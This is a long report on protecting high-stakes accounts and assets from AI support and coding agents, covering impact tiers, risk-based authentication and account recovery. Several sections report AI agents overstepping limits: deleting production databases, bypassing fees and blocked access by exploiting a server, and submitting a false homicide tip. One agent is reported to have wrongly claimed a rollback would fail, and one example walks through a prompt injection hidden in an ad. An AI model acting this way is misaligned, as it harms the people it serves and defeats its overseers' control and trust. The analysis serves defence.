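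An operator's own agent can make attacks easier even if the attacker uses no AI. Deceiving a human help desk is a targeted attack because each victim requires another conversation with staff. An agent that answers within seconds and handles the hundredth similar request no more cautiously than the first removes most of that work. Hired hackers at three services targeted at least 372 Gmail accounts in seven months, whereas the flaw in Meta's recovery tool led the company to notify more than 20,000 people after about six weeks. The difference is very large even if Meta's count is too high.

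### What attackers have done with AI so far

Some criminals have already done what Carlini and colleagues predicted. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes how someone used Anthropic's coding agent to run an extortion scheme. The model chose which data to steal, then read the victims' financial records to decide how much ransom to demand. The full report by Anthropic (2025) also describes a criminal who used AI to analyse logs from password-stealing malware and profile the victims. This criminal was selecting targets after the theft, which the buyers of hijacked company accounts seem to have done badly. But Anthropic chooses which cases to publish and sees only the misuse of its own models, so the reports show that these methods exist but not how common they are.

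Evidence from large numbers of attacks has been less dramatic. Columbia Engineering reported in 2025 that its study with the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks had found that AI now produces over half of spam. The lead author, Hao, said that attackers were mainly using it to remove typing and grammar mistakes "rather than altering attack strategies". This counts somewhat against Carlini and colleagues, though a study of email wording can show little about how senders picked recipients.

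Attacks have become more frequent since then. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the rise to freely available hacking software and cheap models, and said none of the weaknesses involved were new. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 published cases for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself, up from 13 the year before. The database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, so part of the increase may reflect greater attention. Neither source shows whether the typical victim has become more or less valuable.

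Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper but was not changing whom governments target, according to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one Chinese case, operators had Claude score social media posts by political sensitivity and flag people for what they called control. A government that keeps the same criteria but pays less for each investigation can still investigate lower-priority people whom it would once have left alone.

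More attempts need not mean proportionally more break-ins. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n layers of defence, each of which fails with probability p. If N attacks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

Each added layer multiplies an attack's chance of success by p, the chance that the layer fails, so a few layers can offset a huge increase in N, the number of attempts. If every layer fails 1% of the time, three more layers make up for a millionfold increase in attempts. An account that draws a thousand times as many attacks as another needs only two more such layers to be at least as safe. This is a fairly easy way to protect a head of state's account, provided that the layers fail independently. Two checks that run through the same faulty code can fail together,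 so they count as one layer.

### Vandals, thieves, states and stalkers

Whether valuable objects attract more attacks depends on who is attacking and what that person counts as valuable.

Vandals target accounts with large audiences. Herley notes that an attacker who only wants attention doesn't need to do much after getting in, since a few screenshots or a defaced page will do. The difficulty of turning access into money protects many rich people, but it doesn't protect famous people from vandals. The pro-Iranian images posted from the account of the Space Force's most senior enlisted member fit this pattern. News coverage probably exaggerates the pattern, however, because journalists don't report defacements of accounts with few followers.

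Thieves prefer valuable targets when they can see the value, sell what they steal and have to work for each victim. They could see that short usernames were valuable and could sell them, and Meta's agent then removed most of the work of stealing them. In bulk attacks, thieves target almost anyone whose address they have. A valuable account may well be attacked more often than an ordinary one, but most victims are still ordinary people, and their number should grow as attacks become easier.

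State attackers fit the rule most closely. Simoiu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that journalists, politicians and activists face heightened risk. Governments can afford to spend heavily on one person without making a profit, which is why Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make little difference to governments' most sophisticated attacks. CyberScoop reports that a Russian-aligned espionage campaign described in Anthropic's latest report targeted more than 20 organisations. But the value that attracts a state is political or military, and it is not always apparent from the account. An activist's contact list may matter a great deal to one government even if the account has few followers and no resale value.

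The rule doesn't hold for stalkers, because a stalker wants one particular person's account, and that person can be anybody. The effort that protects most people from targeted attacks is also much lower here. Finding personal details such as a pet's name for a million strangers would cost a criminal too much, but a former partner already knows them. An operator can't identify such an account as high-stakes from its follower count or market price, and often only the owner could tell the operator that it is.

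## How a system judges that an account or asset is high-stakes

To limit what an agent does to valuable accounts and assets, an operator can collect facts about each one, such as an account's balance or the number of systems that rely on a database, and convert them into a tier. A gate then looks up the tier before the agent acts. No person has to examine millions of accounts and assets one at a time, but errors in the facts can make the tier wrong.

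### Impact levels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a simple scale for this in 2004. Under *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, usually called FIPS 199, federal agencies rate the harm from three kinds of failure. Confidentiality fails when the wrong people read the information, integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it, and availability when people who need it cannot get at it. Each failure receives one of three impact levels:

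- **Low:** a limited adverse effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals.
- **Moderate:** a serious adverse effect. The organisation can still do its main work, but much less effectively, or people suffer significant harm short of life-threatening injury.
- **High:** a severe or catastrophic adverse effect. The organisation can no longer perform one or more of its main functions, or people may die.

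Agencies write the result as a security category (SC), and the highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system.

Consider the dormant account that holds old photographs and a list of contacts. An intruder could embarrass the owner or send the contacts a scam, and the owner might never notice losing access. A plausible rating is

SC(dormant account) = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

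Someone who knew more than the operator might disagree with this rating. If the account holds the owner's only pictures of a dead parent, which the operator has no way of knowing, deleting them does the owner serious harm, and the integrity rating rises to moderate.

Now take the production database, meaning the live one, of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, wrote that customers use the software for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking, and that some cannot operate without it. A leak would be serious, while losing the data would stop the company's main work:

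SC(production database) = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, high), (availability, high)}

The database as a whole is therefore high-impact. A test copy full of invented bookings would be low on all three counts, even though the same command deletes either one.

FIPS 199, a NIST standard, assigns impact levels to types of information and to whole systems. A social network rated as one system would take the level of its most important accounts, so every change to an account's email address would count as high-impact. An operator who wants to match an agent's autonomy to the stakes has to apply the levels to much smaller units.

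NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) is closer to the support agent's problem because its impact assessment covers the harm from identity failures, such as letting in an impostor. An organisation divides a service's users into groups. For each group, it rates the possible harm as low, moderate or high in five categories: the organisation's mission, its reputation, unauthorised access to information, financial loss, and danger to life, health or the environment. The combined rating gives a starting assurance level from 1 to 3. A password can be enough to log in at level 1, while level 2 requires two factors and level 3 requires a phishing-resistant cryptographic key held in hardware. The organisation can then adjust the level if it records its reasons.

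By this method, the PocketOS staff who can delete the database would form one group and start at level 3. The owner of the dormant account would start at level 1. The head of state, as another member of the public using the same service, would also start at level 1 unless the operator creates a separate group for prominent users. The assessment is also little help when the requester is genuine and the agent makes the mistake.

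### Signals and how to combine them

To rate single accounts and databases, an operator needs signals that software can read. The main candidates all have blind spots:

| Signal | Where a system can find it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Ledgers and credit limits | Accounts that give access to money held elsewhere |
| Audience | Follower counts, verification badges | A small audience that includes ministers or traders |
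| Resale value | Length of the username, common words, known sales | Changes in what buyers want |
| Administrator rights | The permission database | Informal power, such as a shared password |
| Personal data | Data labels, scans for identity numbers | Ordinary facts that endanger one particular person |
| Reversibility | Backup and transaction records | Backups that the same action destroys |
| Dependent systems | Network maps, permission maps, recovery addresses | Links to other companies' services |

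Some signs that an account or asset is high-stakes are more reliable than others. A bank knows each balance to the cent, and a permission database should list every administrator. But people can buy followers, and nobody publishes a dependable price for a username.

Anyone who can edit a signal can also lower the tier. If an agent can mark a database as a test copy, an attacker can have it do that and then ask it to delete the database. Changing a label therefore needs a check at least as strict as the strictest one the label triggers.

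The operator also has to combine the signals. An average would underrate an administrator account with no money and no followers, since a top score on one of seven signals and zero on the rest averages only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking the highest score avoids this, and federal agencies do the same with FIPS 199, but it puts more accounts in the top tier. If each of seven signals independently put 5% of accounts in the top tier, the highest-score rule would put 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, there. The share would be smaller in practice because real signals overlap (famous people are often rich, for example), but each signal the operator adds still brings more accounts under the strict rules.

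### A formula for risk and trust

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of more than 80 papers on the security of AI agents, also take the highest score. They define the risk of permitting an action as

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

The first term, r_conf, is the sensitivity of the data involved. The second, r_rev, is how hard it is to restore the system to its earlier state, so reading a file scores low and deleting a log scores high. The third, r_scope, is how far the effects can spread to other systems. R excludes the likelihood of harm by design, so it measures stakes.

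Doubts about a request go into a separate trust score, T, which is the product of the agent's trust in the information it has read and its trust in the plan and tools it has chosen. The system divides T by the risk, R, and compares the result with two thresholds. The agent acts alone if T/R is above the upper threshold and asks the user if it is between the two. The system blocks the action if T/R is below the lower threshold.

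In one of the paper's examples, an attacker has hidden text in a web advertisement telling the user's agent to transfer 100 to another account. Text from an unverified web page gets a trust value of 0.1, which is multiplied by the software's 90% confidence that it read the text correctly to give 0.09. Trust in the plan is 0.3 because the user was only browsing, and the risk is 1.0. Trust divided by risk (T/R) is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, far below the example's threshold of 1.5. The system should block the transfer under the paper's rule, but in the example the phone asks the user to confirm it.

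The risk figure is the weakest part of the example. Shi and colleagues assign 1.0 because the agent calls a function that transfers money. They don't work out the three terms, so the amount and the account don't affect the result, although the formula could reflect the object acted upon. Since trust cannot exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach a threshold of 1.5, so even the rightful owner could not have the agent send a few dollars unattended.

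The three terms also leave out most of what makes a head of state's account important. The operator can restore the old email address on that account as easily as on the dormant one, and the paper treats effects confined to one user's session as narrow in scope. It measures scope by technical connections, such as everything a user can reach through a map of permissions. These measures work well for a company's administrator account, but an operator would need another term for the harm when millions of people believe a false announcement. Shi and colleagues offer the framework mainly as a way to organise existing research, so such gaps are unsurprising.

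### Value that no signal shows

An operator using the signals in the table would probably put a little-known dissident's account in the lowest tier, although a government could use its private messages to identify people to arrest. The operator could search messages for political content, but it would then be compiling the list that the government wants. Letting owners declare that they are at risk is safer, but some will not know that they can, and others will not trust the operator with the information.

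An email inbox can be worth far more than the messages in it, because other services send their password-reset links there. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract those links. The email provider could estimate how many services depend on an inbox by counting the senders of login notices and resets, though this would intrude somewhat on the user's privacy. A shop that has the same address on file knows only that its own account is linked to the inbox.

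### Labels that go stale

The stakes of an account or asset can change, as when a junior employee becomes an administrator or a test database starts serving paying customers. A system that works out the tier at each request, instead of relying on a label stored last year, catches any such change that someone has recorded. NIST added recommended metrics for continuous evaluation to its 2025 guidelines, but these measure how well a whole service is working, and a service can perform well overall while a few accounts are in the wrong tier.

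An account can also remain high-stakes after it becomes inactive. Someone defaced the Obama White House account, which had been dormant since 2017. A rule that moved inactive accounts to a lower tier would have weakened its protection. A cautious operator could raise an account's tier immediately but lower it only after a person reviews the change.

### Small actions that add up

Rating each account or asset separately misses the combined harm when many are affected. Most of the people Meta notified about the Instagram takeovers probably had accounts that any scheme would have rated low, yet losing so many accounts together was a serious incident. Harm can also build up over the steps of a single task. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that lists the files in a directory, which is harmless, and later deletes everything on the machine. A system that judges only the next step will approve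 the first action regardless of what it leads to.

They argue that no checker can determine, for every agent, whether it would ever break a rule. If such a checker existed, someone could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and breaks a rule, by deleting the root directory, only if the program finishes. Checking that agent would show whether the program ever finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no general method can determine that.

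The proof is less discouraging than it looks, because a gate can block a deletion when the agent issues the command, without having to foresee it. Prediction matters more when no single step is drastic, as when an agent copies a customer list one record at a time. In that case, the operator needs a running count and a rule that raises the tier as the count grows. A count per requester would miss an attacker who spreads requests across thousands of fake accounts, so the operator also needs a count across everything the agent does. At Meta, that could have been the number of reset links the tool sent to addresses not on file.

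### When strict treatment reveals value

An attacker can also learn from the tiers, because a visible handoff to staff can be one of the telltale signs that Herley's targeted attackers need. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent hands requests to staff for 90% of viable targets and 1% of all other accounts. Handoffs are then 90 times as common among viable targets. An attacker could send the same request about a million accounts and study only those for which the agent handed the request to staff.

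Visibly stricter checks can reveal that an account is high-stakes. This could expose a dissident who asked for protection or an administrator whose role is not public, though it gives away nothing about a head of state. The operator can hide the difference by sending every requester the same reply, such as a promise to write to the address on file, and applying the stricter checks afterwards. Ordinary users then wait longer, which loses some of the speed that tiers are meant to preserve.

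### Deleted databases

Several agents have damaged or misused important accounts and assets because nothing made them treat those differently. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted data from the production database of a project by the investor Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually.

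The freeze in effect labeled the whole project as off limits, but it was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. A label would have helped if it had controlled access to the live database, but another written warning probably would not have. The agent also gave a wrong answer about the rollback, which is a reason to get information about reversibility from the backup system and never from the agent.

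In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that this took nine seconds and that the damage should have stayed within staging, an environment kept apart for testing. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

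Here the labels existed, because PocketOS kept staging and production as separate environments. They had no effect, because the agent had a token (a digital key) that worked in both, and Railway's interface deleted storage volumes without asking for confirmation. Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. If Railway had checked whether the volume was in production and held the command until a person confirmed it, the database would probably have survived. A simple check for backups might have made matters worse, because it would have found some and rated the deletion reversible, even though the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

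### Other people's websites

Both of those agents were working on their own users' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude models did to websites belonging to others. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and used the tip form to report having seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

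Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions. These rules restricted particular actions but still let the model submit forms, which on most random pages do little more than sign someone up for a newsletter. Anyone reading the police page could tell it was serious, but the site had no label in the test system that could have stopped the submission. Blocking forms on police and government sites would have prevented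 this tip, but it would not cover every sensitive page an agent might reach at random, such as a crisis line or a court's filing system run by a contractor. For a test like this one, Anthropic could have treated every unlabelled site as high-stakes and had the agent stop before submitting. Instructing the agent to stop may not be enough, since Fortune reported that in a separate case a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first.

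In other cases the restriction was obvious. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and ran its own commands there. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. A fee or blocked access already marks a resource as off limits, so another label would probably have changed little. A gate on the agent's outgoing requests might have worked. Anthropic said that its new tooling blocked all the cases it had described, though the company already knew what those cases looked like. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, noted that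 Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs affected, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

A label can also be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. This is a single transcript from a hacking test, and a support agent might well respond better to a clear warning. In the tests, a working network block would have stopped the attacks whatever the model believed about its target.

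## Risk-based authentication and account recovery

An operator that has sorted its accounts into tiers must still decide how much proof to require before an agent acts. Websites have faced a similar problem for years, because someone who enters the right password may have stolen it. Many large sites use risk-based authentication (RBA), which requires extra proof only when a login looks unusual. RBA is an obvious model for a support agent because it adjusts its checks automatically for millions of accounts, but it mainly measures how unusual a login looks and takes very little account of what an intruder could do afterwards.

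### From features to a decision

Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth (2020), in *Is This Really You?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The user enters the correct password, and the website records features of the login. These can include the IP address (a network address that reveals a rough location), the browser, the language setting and the time of day.
2. The website compares these features with earlier logins and calculates a risk score.
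3. Thresholds sort the score into low, medium or high risk.
4. At low risk, the user gets in. At medium risk, the website asks for extra proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone. At high risk, it can block the login, but websites rarely do this because an owner whom the system misjudged would have no way back in.

Companies seldom publish the details of their risk-based authentication, so Wiefling and colleagues tested eight services from the outside. They invented 28 people, opened 224 accounts for them, and had software log in from the same place for weeks before changing something. When they changed only the IP address, Google, Amazon and LinkedIn asked for extra proof of identity once the new location was far enough away. The games shop GOG.com asked even when the new address was in the same city, while Facebook, Steam, Twitch and iCloud never asked.

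### The score

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, made the first public evaluation of such a system, using data from LinkedIn. Their score compares two explanations of a login: how likely it would be if an attacker were responsible, and how likely if the owner were. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, use a simplified version and think that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn probably rely on something similar:

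S = [ ∏ₖ p(FVᵏ) / p(FVᵏ | u, legit) ] × p(u | attack) / p(u | legit)

The symbol ∏ₖ means that the system works out the fraction for each feature k and multiplies the results. The terms are:

- **p(FVᵏ)** is the share of all logins on the service that have this feature value, such as this country. It stands in for the chance that an attacker would show the same value.
- **p(FVᵏ | u, legit)** is the share of this user's own past logins that have it.
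- **p(u | attack)** is the chance that an attack, if there is one, is aimed at user u.
- **p(u | legit)** is the share of all legitimate logins that belong to user u.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a service has one million users and 20 million past logins. One user has the average 20 logins, all from the same country and browser. A new country would have a probability of zero in this user's history, and the system cannot divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore reserve some probability for unseen values. If the system allows for five unseen countries, each gets 1/25, or 0.04, and the familiar country gets the remaining 0.8. The same calculation applies to browsers.

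| Part of the score | Usual login | Unusual login |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.04 = 2 |
| Browser | 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625 | 0.20 / 0.04 = 5 |
| User | 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1 | 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1 |
| Score | about 0.16 | 10 |

If the service requires extra proof for scores above 1 and blocks logins that score above 200, the usual login goes through and the unusual one requires a code. The unusual login scores 64 times as high, entirely because of the country and the browser. The user's fraction is the same in both columns, and p(u | attack) is the only term in the formula that can account for this person being a more likely target than others.

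Now suppose the user is a head of state, and the operator thinks attackers are 1,000 times as likely to choose this account as an average one. Both scores rise a thousandfold, to about 156 and 10,000. The head of state must then give extra proof at every ordinary login, which amounts to permanent MFA, and cannot log in from a new browser on a foreign trip. A weight of 5 would give scores of about 0.8 and 50, which lead to the same decisions as no weight, because a small weight affects only borderline logins. A large weight outweighs everything else the system has measured, and an operator that wants that effect could more simply require MFA.

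The formula also gives inactive accounts higher risk scores. If the owner of the dormant account has logged in only once, p(u | legit) is one in 20 million, and the user's fraction is 20 instead of 1. Without weighting for prominence, the dormant account therefore starts with a higher score than the head of state's. This helps protect an account that nobody is watching, but it does not reflect the stakes.

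Freeman and colleagues suggest that a social network could estimate p(u | attack) from a user's connections, followers and posts. This would help with famous people but do little for a company administrator with no followers. It would also measure only how likely an attack is, so two accounts that are equally likely to be attacked would get the same weight, even if a break-in would bankrupt one owner and only embarrass the other.

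### Attackers who imitate the owner

To make the calculation manageable, Freeman and colleagues assume that an attacker's location and browser do not depend on who the victim is. That is reasonable for an attacker trying a million stolen passwords, but a targeted attacker can find out where the victim lives and use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be there, as attackers reportedly did in the Instagram takeovers. The score is therefore least reliable against targeted attackers, who are also the most likely to go after a head of state.

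In LinkedIn's data, about 96% of legitimate logins came from a country the user had logged in from before. In one attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, only 1% did, so a rule that flagged new countries would have caught nearly all of it. But among accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised, the figure was 93%. LinkedIn was already checking countries, so these were the intruders who had got past that check. The full score did much better than the country rule. It used only IP addresses and browser details, and the 10% of logins it rated most suspicious included 89% of the known takeover attempts.

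### A year of logins at Telenor

Wiefling and colleagues tested the simplified score on a much larger service, the single login that customers of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor use for things such as cloud storage and bills. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts between February 2020 and February 2021. The researchers replayed the genuine logins in order and added four kinds of attacker, all of whom had the right password:

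- The naive attacker logs in from anywhere in the world.
- The VPN attacker appears to be in the victim's country and uses a popular browser.
- The targeted attacker also knows the victim's location, device and browser, and imitates them.
- The very targeted attacker uses everything there is to know about one victim. For this group, the researchers replayed 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had detected.

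They then set the threshold to stop a given share of each group and counted how often real users would have been asked for extra proof. The table shows the median number of logins per request, for users with 12 earlier logins on record.

| Share of attackers stopped | Naive | VPN | Targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | not asked | 12 | 12 |

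The service could stop 99% of targeted attackers while letting the typical user through without extra proof three times out of four. Very targeted attackers were harder to tell from owners. Stopping 78% of them required requesting extra proof at every sixth login, and stopping 90% required requesting it every time, at which point RBA has no advantage over ordinary MFA.

These rates depend on how often people log in. The average Telenor customer had only about four logins on record, and stopping 99.5% of even naive attackers meant asking that customer for extra proof at every second login. With the threshold set to stop 99% of VPN and targeted attackers, daily users had to give extra proof at about every fourth login, and people who logged in weekly or less often had to give it almost every time.

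Most real attacks were crude. About 97% of those the researchers identified came from a different country than the victim's. The strong results for targeted attackers are less certain, because the researchers simulated these attackers using addresses and browsers from failed logins. A patient human attacker might imitate the victim better. The 87 real takeovers avoid that problem, but they are a small sample and include only those Telenor noticed.

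### Why attack data made the score worse

In most of these tests, the researchers treated every user as equally likely to be attacked. They also tried estimating p(u | attack) from the number of failed logins on each account, reasoning that an account with many failures has probably been a target before. This made RBA worse against three of the four attacker groups, because the service had to ask real users for extra proof more often to stop the same share of naive, VPN and targeted attackers.

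The weighting raised the scores of accounts that had been attacked before and lowered everyone else's. An attack on an account with no history of failures therefore looked safer than it would have without the weighting, and the service could catch it only by lowering the threshold for all users. Adding data on the browsers and addresses that attackers used made the results even worse. Attackers mostly chose popular browsers, so the many owners who used the same ones looked suspicious. Wiefling and colleagues concluded that services should use attack data "with caution or not at all".

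This is weak evidence against giving prominent people stricter checks. Failed logins measure past password guessing, so a head of state whose account nobody has tried yet would get the lowest possible weight. The researchers left followers and other signs of prominence to further research. Their one favourable result slightly supports stricter checks for prominent people. Against the very targeted attackers, weighting by failed logins reduced the number of requests at most settings, since these victims had often been attacked before. That trade-off might be acceptable for a service focused on a few heavily targeted accounts, but probably not for one with millions of ordinary users.

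Some companies may already treat accounts differently based on their prominence. Makowski and Pöhn (2023), in *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited*, investigated a suspicion that Facebook gives certain accounts "VIP" treatment. They created six accounts with different levels of activity and found no difference in how Facebook handled them. But the most developed account was only a month old and had five friends and five group memberships, so the test was unlikely to reveal how Facebook treats a celebrity's account.

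### Putting the stakes into the decision

More recent work treats likelihood and harm separately. In *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026), the system first estimates the probability that the person logging in is an impostor. It then accepts, challenges or rejects the login, whichever has the lowest expected cost, including financial loss and inconvenience to the user.

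Suppose a login has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from an impostor, and that challenging a genuine user costs the equivalent of $1 in lost time and annoyance. If an intruder could do $100 of damage, the expected loss is 10 cents, and the system should let the login through. If the intruder could do $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $1,000, and the system should require more proof, even though the login is no more suspicious.

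*A Requirement-Based Framework for Engineering Adaptive Authentication* (2026) similarly multiplies the likelihood of each kind of attack by the harm it would do, and takes the highest result as the total risk. This would suit a support agent better than a weight on p(u | attack), because the operator could take the harm directly from the account's tier. But the decision would then depend on the tier being right, so a dissident whom no signal identifies would still get the same light checks.

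### What the extra proof stops

A suspicious score is useful only if the impostor then fails the challenge. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, nearly all of them from 2018. For each type of challenge, they measured the share of attempts it stopped:

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
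| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tapping a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code sent by SMS | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | too few cases |
| Stating the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Stating the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

A challenge that works almost perfectly for an ordinary account can thus work poorly for an account that someone is determined to enter. SMS challenges failed to stop targeted attackers about a quarter of the time. The figures for targeted attacks come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points for SMS codes and 9 for prompts. Prompts may work better because they show the location and type of device trying to log in, so the owner may notice that something is wrong.

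Questions about personal facts did badly because attackers ask for the answers on phishing pages. An agent that tries to verify someone's identity by chatting about the account would probably have the same weakness.

Login challenges burden genuine users. Google's *New research* (2019), a blog post on the study, reports that 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged and 34% could not recall their secondary email address. However, Doerfler and colleagues found that over 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time. Users who had chosen MFA, and so expected to be challenged, passed 82% of SMS challenges, compared with 45% for users whom Google challenged at random on a familiar device. The random group could skip the challenge after five seconds, which explains part of the gap. Even so, owners of high-stakes accounts would probably cope better with strict checks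 if the operator warned them in advance.

These results are dated. Bots failed every challenge that used a code because they could not get the code in time. Software that can hold a convincing conversation with the victim might do better today.

### Passkeys

An attacker can talk an account owner into handing over a code or tapping "yes" on a prompt. A passkey prevents most of these attacks. The user's device stores a secret cryptographic key and uses it to sign a fresh challenge from the website, which holds the matching public key. The browser ties the signature to the website's real address, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use on the real site.

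Security keys, small hardware devices that work on the same principle, stopped both of the targeted attacks they faced in the Google study. Google also found that no user who relied exclusively on them fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. Two attacks are too few to measure a success rate, but the design gives good reason to expect a high one. Some protection programmes require people at risk to use these keys.

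The remaining problem is losing the key. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) compares passkeys that never leave one device with passkeys that a cloud service copies to the user's other devices. An owner who loses the device holding a device-bound passkey loses the passkey too. Synced passkeys make lockouts less likely and cost nothing, whereas a separate security key costs from $30 to over $100. However, an intruder who gets into the cloud account may also get the passkeys, so the protection depends partly on how the cloud provider restores access for customers who are locked out.

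### Recovery as the way around a strong login

Account recovery has to accept other evidence of identity from owners who have lost their password, phone or key. An attacker who can't defeat the login can claim to be one of these owners, and this route becomes more attractive as the login gets stronger.

Risk-based authentication helps less during account recovery, because an owner who has just lost a phone is likely to be using a new device, perhaps while travelling, and so resembles an attacker. Questions about the account's history don't distinguish owners from attackers well either. In Doerfler and colleagues' data, asking when the account was created stopped 91% of phishing attacks, but only 34% of the users who attempted an answer during recovery got it right.

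Google dealt with this partly by limiting people's choices. Its system picked the strongest challenge that the owner should be able to pass, and someone who failed could not switch to a weaker kind. It accepted weak evidence such as the creation date only for accounts without MFA, required several challenges in a row, and blocked recovery attempts from devices or networks that it considered high-risk. A support agent trained to be helpful may well offer an easier method when the first one fails. To prevent that, the operator can enforce the order of challenges in a gate that the agent cannot change.

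### What the NIST guidelines require

SP 800-63B-4 (2025), the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, sets rules for login and account recovery at three assurance levels. At higher levels, the service can be more confident that the person logging in controls the credentials tied to the account. The rules bind federal agencies, and companies can adopt them voluntarily.

| Level | To log in | To recover the account |
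| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One factor, such as a password | One recovery code |
| 2 | Two factors; the service must also offer a phishing-resistant option | Two recovery codes obtained in different ways, or one code plus one remaining factor, or a repeat of the original identity check |
| 3 | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that nobody can copy off the device | The same as level 2, unless the original identity check took place in person with staff present; then a biometric match with the sample taken that day |

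Level 3 requires a key that cannot be copied, so synced passkeys do not qualify. At any level, a service could use RBA to add checks when it sees suspicious signs such as an unexpected location, but it could not accept a low risk score in place of a required factor.

A recovery code can come from a list the owner saved earlier, a message to an address on file, or a trusted friend or relative the owner named in advance. A code sent by text message expires after 10 minutes, and one sent by email after 24 hours. The service must confirm a recovery address by sending a code to it before relying on it. This rule would have prevented Meta's tool from sending reset links to addresses that had no connection with the account.

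The level 3 entry in the table has a weak point. The owner needs a hardware key to log in, but someone with two recovery codes can get in without the key unless the identity check took place in person. An attacker who has broken into the owner's email and found a photograph of the saved codes therefore does not need the key. To close this gap for a head of state, the operator must have met the person and taken a biometric sample before anything went wrong, because a support agent cannot make up for that step afterwards, however strict its instructions are.

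The guidelines also allow other recovery methods, such as dealing with an agent of the service, if the service analyses the risk and documents the method. NIST presumably meant human staff, but the wording does not exclude software. The strength of such a method would then depend mostly on how honestly the company analyses the risk.

### Adding a new way to log in

An intruder who briefly gets into an account may try to keep access by adding their own phone or key. NIST requires the user to authenticate before adding a credential, at either the highest level the account currently supports or the highest level at which the new credential will be used, whichever is lower. If an account already has a level 3 key, an intruder with only a stolen password cannot add another level 3 key.

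If the account has only a password, though, the password is enough to add a security key, so an intruder with the password could add their own key and make the account harder for the owner to recover. The rule doesn't depend on the account's value, so a valuable account with a weak login stays easy to take over until the operator or the owner improves the login. NIST encourages services to have users keep at least two separate ways to log in, which also reduces the number of people who need account recovery.

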